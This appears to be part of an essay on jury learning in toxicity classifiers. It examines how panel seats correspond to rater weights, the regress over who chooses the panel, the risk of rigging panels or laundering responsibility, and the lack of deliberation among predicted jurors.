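Take a comment that group A scores 0.7 on average and group B scores 1.5. The platform removes comments with a panel average of 1 or more. If group B holds a share $w$ of the seats, the average is

$$0.7(1-w) + 1.5w = 0.7 + 0.8w$$

It reaches 1 when $w$ is 37.5%, or four and a half seats out of twelve. The last column of the table shows the weight a group B rater would need, relative to a group A rater, to produce the same average from a pool that is 80% group A.

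| Seats for group B | Panel average | Comment | Weight of a B rater (A rater = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | Stays | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.97 | Stays | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.03 | Goes | 2.9 |
| 6 | 1.10 | Goes | 4.0 |

The result in this case depends on whoever assigns the fifth seat. Choosing between four and five seats also means choosing whether to count group B's raters twice or almost three times.

Survey researchers make the same adjustment when a sample doesn't match the population. Eckman and colleagues used their formula, called post-stratification, to correct rating data. Each rater in group $s$ gets the weight $P_s/S_s$, where $P_s$ is the share the group ought to have and $S_s$ is its share of the raters. If $m_s$ is the group's average score, the weighted average over all raters is

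$$\sum_s S_s \cdot \frac{P_s}{S_s} \cdot m_s = \sum_s P_s\, m_s$$

The right-hand side is also the expected average of a panel on which each group has a share $P_s$ of the seats. With five seats for group B, the weights are 0.73 for each group A rater and 2.08 for each group B rater. The result is again 1.03.

So if a panel averages scores and has the same composition for every comment, allocating its seats is the same as weighting the ratings. A developer who never meant to change such a panel wouldn't need an annotator-level model, because an ordinary model trained with squared error on the reweighted ratings would be trained to predict the same average.

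### Where seats and weights come apart

The equivalence fails when jurors vote instead of giving scores. Suppose three groups hold five, five and two seats, each group votes as a bloc, and seven votes win. Any two groups can then outvote the third, so the group with two seats has exactly as much power as the groups with five. If one group gets seven seats, it wins every vote and the other five seats are worthless. Real groups seldom vote as blocs, which softens the effect, but half the seats need not mean half the influence. A median of the jurors' own scores behaves much like a vote, because it crosses the cut-off only when about half the jurors do. (The median in jury learning is taken over the averages of many panels, so it stays close to the weighted average.)

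The simulated juries in Freedman's experiment show the same thing with rankings. Each mixed jury had equal numbers of voters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Across three questions and four voting rules, the mixed juries' most frequent winner always matched that of the 16th-century or the 20th-century jury, and never that of the 21st-century jury. Traditionalists from the two earlier centuries had similar preferences, so their votes combined, while the modern progressives had fewer allies. Freedman invented these voters, but real people's votes would add up the same way.

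If the panel changes with the comment's topic, no single set of rater weights can reproduce it, so the developer would need separate weights for each topic. The developer would still be choosing weights, and someone would also have to decide which topic each comment belongs to.

Prediction errors are the most worrying exception. Suppose the model pulls group B's predicted score a fifth of the way towards group A's, from 1.5 to 1.34. With five seats for group B, the panel's average drops from 1.03 to 0.97 and the comment stays. Group B's five seats now have the effect of four, though the published composition would still list five. Lowmanstone and colleagues found larger errors for raters who often disagree with others, so this could well happen to the groups a developer wanted to strengthen.

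### Who picks the people who pick the panel?

If a panel should settle disputed comments because no single person has the standing to do so, the same reasoning seems to require a second panel to choose the first panel's members, a third to choose the second's, and so on. Political philosophers call this regress the democratic boundary problem. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) explains that a democracy needs a rule about who may vote before it can hold its first vote, so it can't be "democratic all the way down".

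Miller describes two responses to this problem and finds neither satisfactory. The conservative response keeps the inherited boundaries, since any others would be arbitrary too. A platform that followed it would keep its implicit jury. But redrawing political boundaries has sometimes produced better democracies. The radical response treats every boundary as permanently open to challenge. A platform that reconsidered the jury's composition after each unpopular verdict would never apply a consistent standard.

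One possible stopping point is a procedure that people would not vote to replace. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative would get enough votes to replace it when the vote is held under the rule itself. Some societies have no self-stable rule, but a stable arrangement always exists if the society can use one rule for ordinary decisions and another for changing the rules.

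Their example of an unstable arrangement is California, where school bonds needed a two-thirds majority but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4% of voters lowered it to 55%. A platform could avoid this instability by making its panel's composition harder to change than any single verdict.

A stable composition could still shut out a small minority, though, so stability doesn't prove fairness, and Barbera and Jackson don't claim it does. A stricter test would require a rule to select itself whatever people's preferences are. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) describes Semih Koray's proof that, with three or more options and some standard conditions, only dictatorship passes this test.

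Legal authority is a more practical way to end the argument. A legislature could prescribe how platforms compose their panels, or the company could decide because it owns the site. Either would have a recognised power to decide, but the legislature has its own boundary problem, and owning the site is a weak reason to think the company's choice of panel is fair.

*Who Should Decide?* (2024) offers a better solution than holding a further vote. It argues that the purpose of a practice and the values behind it settle who should decide. A university may let a whole department choose a new lecturer, or a small committee, or a committee with outside experts. Each of these can be justified by what it does for teaching and research, but letting the candidates choose can't. Content moderation also has purposes, such as keeping abuse from driving its targets away and treating speakers fairly. I expect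 arguments from these purposes to rule out many bad panels, but rarely to settle whether a group should have four seats or five.

With random selection, nobody chooses the individual members, but somebody still defines the pool. In US courts, two sides also strike people from a randomly drawn pool. *Selecting Proportional Juries* (Takatsuji, 2026) shows how much the jury's makeup depends on the procedure the two sides follow. Suppose a pool has 70 blue and 30 red members, and two sides, one favouring each colour, have to seat ten jurors. With 45 strikes each, the side that prefers blue can remove every red member. If each side instead picks five jurors, the side that prefers red can fill half the jury with red members, who make up only 30% of the pool.

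Takatsuji proves that a suitable mix of strikes and picks lets each side guarantee its proportional share, here seven blue and three red. In this example, one side should have roughly nine strikes for every pick the other side has made. Each side then picks the people it most wants and strikes those it least wants. The method stops either side from dominating, but it protects the pool's shares, so on the toxicity data it would preserve the proportions of the implicit jury. It also needs exactly two sides. Platforms usually have more, and Takatsuji reports impossibility results for that case.

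The regress could also end when the people affected accept the arrangement. Miller doubts that being affected is enough to entitle someone to a say. When firms bid for a government contract, their employees have a lot at stake, but nobody thinks they should help award it, though they can demand that the decision-makers consider their interests fairly. Miller finds it more plausible to include everyone who is subject to a body's binding decisions, which on a platform would cover people who write comments as well as the people those comments target. Even this principle assumes that someone has already decided what the body may rule on and where its decisions apply.

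To end the regress, a panel would also need what political scientists call "diffuse support," the goodwill that leads people to tolerate decisions they dislike. Pan and colleagues give the example of the US Supreme Court, whose standing did not measurably fall after it decided the contested presidential election of 2000. In their experiment, however, people's agreement with a decision mattered more than who had made it, so a platform can't count on people continuing to accept a panel's decisions after the first few unpopular ones.

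None of these stopping points produces a single correct panel composition. But the regress often makes no practical difference. If every plausible selection committee would give group B at least five seats on the panel, the platform removes the comment whichever committee it uses.

### What moving the decision can achieve

The sceptic is right that choosing a panel means choosing weights, but every classifier trained on several people's judgments has weights. Recruitment usually sets them, so nobody has to defend them as a deliberate choice. When a developer sets the panel's composition, other people can ask about that decision. Freedman defends explicit voting on the same grounds, arguing that people can audit, debate and adjust a procedure only if they can see it.

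The weights also become much easier to change, because a new panel doesn't require retraining the model. If members of a forum complain that their views count for too little, the developer can adjust the weights and show them the new verdicts the same day.

A panel's composition can also apply to thousands of comments not yet written, so people can debate it before they know whom it will favour. Barbera and Jackson show why the timing matters. Suppose removing a comment takes 60 votes out of 100, and 55 people want it removed. They would like to lower the threshold to 50, but if that also takes 60 votes, the other 45 will block it. Once people know what they want done with the comment, they vote the same way on the rule. Before then, someone who might be insulted one month and have a comment removed the next has a reason to care about both sides.

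This advantage is limited because users who generally want more comments removed will ask for more seats for strict groups. Voters in Barbera and Jackson's model behave similarly. They don't know what they will want in a particular case, but they know how likely they are to want change, and they favour rules on that basis. Still, arguing about a general standard is better than arguing about whether to protect a particular friend or enemy.

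The panel's composition affects the verdict on only some comments. It makes no difference when all the groups' averages fall on the same side of the cut-off, and even the moderators' panels changed only 13.6% of verdicts. People who disagree about how to allocate the seats can therefore agree on most verdicts and concentrate on the rest.

Gordon and colleagues describe their method as a form of procedural justice, which concerns whether a decision was made in the right way and doesn't guarantee a fair result. They don't expect it to change much about who holds power on platforms. The reply to the sceptic succeeds on these modest terms, because making a decision by a rule is better than leaving it to who happened to be recruited, provided people really can contest the rule.

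### Searching for a convenient panel

Because the panel is easy to change, it is also easy to rig. Twelve seats can be divided among six groups in 6,188 ways, and once the model has predicted every rater's score, a computer can work out all the resulting verdicts almost instantly. Whoever chooses the panel can start from the verdict they want and look for a respectable panel that produces it. The software for finding counterfactual juries, which is meant to explain verdicts, would automate this search.

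A company that has seen the verdicts can usually find a justification for the panel it prefers. Suppose group B consists of Hispanic and non-White raters. Five of the twelve seats would match their share of the US population, about 42%, and four might match their share of the platform's users. Both principles are reasonable, so the company can adopt whichever one keeps the comment up.

*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises a related concern about systems that try to mirror a population's opinions. It is unclear whether that population should be all users, a local community, experts or marginalised groups, and a match that appears neutral can hide how somebody arrived at it. The claim that a panel reflects the public depends on a choice of which public to use, as well as on measurement.

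Using the same panel composition for all comments limits this kind of search, because a panel tuned to clear one comment also changes the verdicts on many others. Letting the panel vary by topic removes much of that protection. With twenty topics, a chooser can tune twenty panels separately and plausibly justify each one by its members' relevant experience.

Publishing the composition helps outsiders notice a strange panel, but it doesn't help them detect that the company picked a sensible-looking one from thousands. Publishing how much each verdict depends on the allocation of seats would help more. In the example, the platform could state in a notice that the comment stays up with up to four seats for group B and is removed with five or more. The platform could also set a range of acceptable compositions in advance, say three to six seats, and send comments to human moderators whenever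 the verdict changes within that range, so that the person who assigns the fifth seat doesn't decide the case alone.

### "The jury decided"

A company can also use a panel to avoid blame. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe a department chair who wants to abolish an unpopular subject but fears the colleagues who teach it. The chair has the authority to abolish it alone, but instead appoints a committee of people known to oppose the subject and, when the teachers complain, tells them that the committee made the decision.

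Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering. Someone responsible for a matter gives another person or process a part in causing the outcome and presents that process as neutral or reliable. This obscures their own part, and they fail to account for what happened. A platform would meet every condition if it chose a panel based on the verdicts it would give, called it a diverse jury, and referred people whose comments were removed to "the jury's decision".

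Jury learning makes it easier to choose a panel for its verdict than appointing a committee does. Whoever appoints a committee has good reason to expect a certain result, but the members can still reach a different one, publish a dissent or resign. With jury learning, a company can calculate a panel's predicted verdict before adopting the panel, and the raters whose judgments are predicted usually don't know they are on it.

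Gordon and colleagues call this danger "abdication of responsibility" and insist that the organisation that deploys the classifier remains answerable for its decisions. They trace the problem to their method leaving open who controls the tool and what policy governs its use, including which comments go to a jury, when to convene a new one, and what to do when a human moderator disagrees.

A platform can use a panel without laundering its decision if it says how many seats it gave each group, explains why, and stands by the result. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) lists what such an account should include when a system excludes a claim: what it excludes, why, who had the authority to decide, what the dissenters said where it is safe to record it, and how to appeal. A list of twelve seats provides very little of this information.

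### Decisions that no seating can undo

Other choices shape the verdict before anyone composes a panel, and the cut-off is the easiest of these to compare with seats. In the two-group example, each seat that moves from group A to group B raises the average by 0.067 points. Lowering the cut-off from 1 to 0.95 therefore has the same effect on this comment as giving group B its fifth seat. If the platform sets the cut-off at 2 instead, the comment stays up even if group B holds all twelve seats. The engineer who sets the cut-off could therefore have more influence than the people who negotiate the panel's composition.

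Recruitment matters even when every group has members in the dataset. Extra seats for group B help only if its raters resemble the rest of the group. Suppose the paid raters score the comment 1.5 on average, but the whole group would score it 1.3. With five seats, the average should be 0.95 rather than 1.03, and the comment should stay. Adding more seats for the group makes this error larger. Reweighting has the same weakness, because it can correct for how many raters came from a group but not for which people volunteered.

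Choosing the panel later also cannot bring back raters whom a quality filter removed, like the 19 in DICES-350, and the developer may not know they existed.

The wording of the question put to raters also limits the panel. The raters in the toxicity data said how toxic a comment was. Many of them would never remove a comment from a platform, yet a predicted panel turns their toxicity scores into removals. Choosing a different panel, however balanced, can't recover their views on removal. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* calls for treating labels as records of who had the authority to define what mattered, and warns that a system can offer many perspectives while keeping one fixed set of concepts.

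Miller's distinction between who decides and what they may decide also applies here. A company could give users complete control over the panel's composition but send it only trivial insults to judge, while its own staff handle everything that might upset advertisers.

### Jurors who never talk to each other

Members of a real jury hear each other's reasons. Suppose a comment contains a coded insult that only two of twelve jurors recognise. Those two would score it 3, and the other ten would score it 0.5. The average would be 0.92, so the comment would stay. In a discussion, the two could explain the code. If the others then raised their scores to 1.5, the average would be 1.75.

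A predicted panel can reach the same verdict if the developer seats a third person who recognises the insult, which raises the average to 1.13. But the developer would have to know in advance who understands the code, which a discussion would have revealed. Giving extra seats to people with relevant experience partly substitutes for letting them speak, but it adds to their votes without giving anyone else a reason to agree with them.

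Reflecting alone can also change people's answers, as it did for the raters of *VariErr NLI*. Jurors modelled on first reactions don't reconsider their answers, and they can't ask for the context of a remark or propose a compromise.

A person can also affect a real jury without sitting on it. *Down to the Last Strike* (2025) describes a 2012 study that used chance differences between jury pools to measure how a pool's racial make-up affected trial outcomes. The effect disappeared if the pool included at least one Black person, even if that person never sat on the jury. On a predicted panel, adding someone to the pool without seating them doesn't change any juror's score.

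Discussion also has drawbacks. Confident speakers can sway people who know more than they do, and Gordon and colleagues mention that groups sometimes end up with more extreme views than their members held at the start. Predicted jurors avoid both problems, and they can judge a million comments a day, which no deliberating group could. However, part of the case for juries in a democracy is that ordinary people reason together, which is why Pan and colleagues define juries of users as deliberative bodies. That part of the case doesn't apply to a predicted panel, because its jurors don't deliberate.

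To recover some of what is lost, a developer could have small groups of raters discuss a sample of comments and then rate them again alone. A model trained on the second ratings would predict people's views after they had heard some reasons. Its predictions of how they would respond to an argument about a new comment would still be guesses. The developer would also have to decide who sat in each group.
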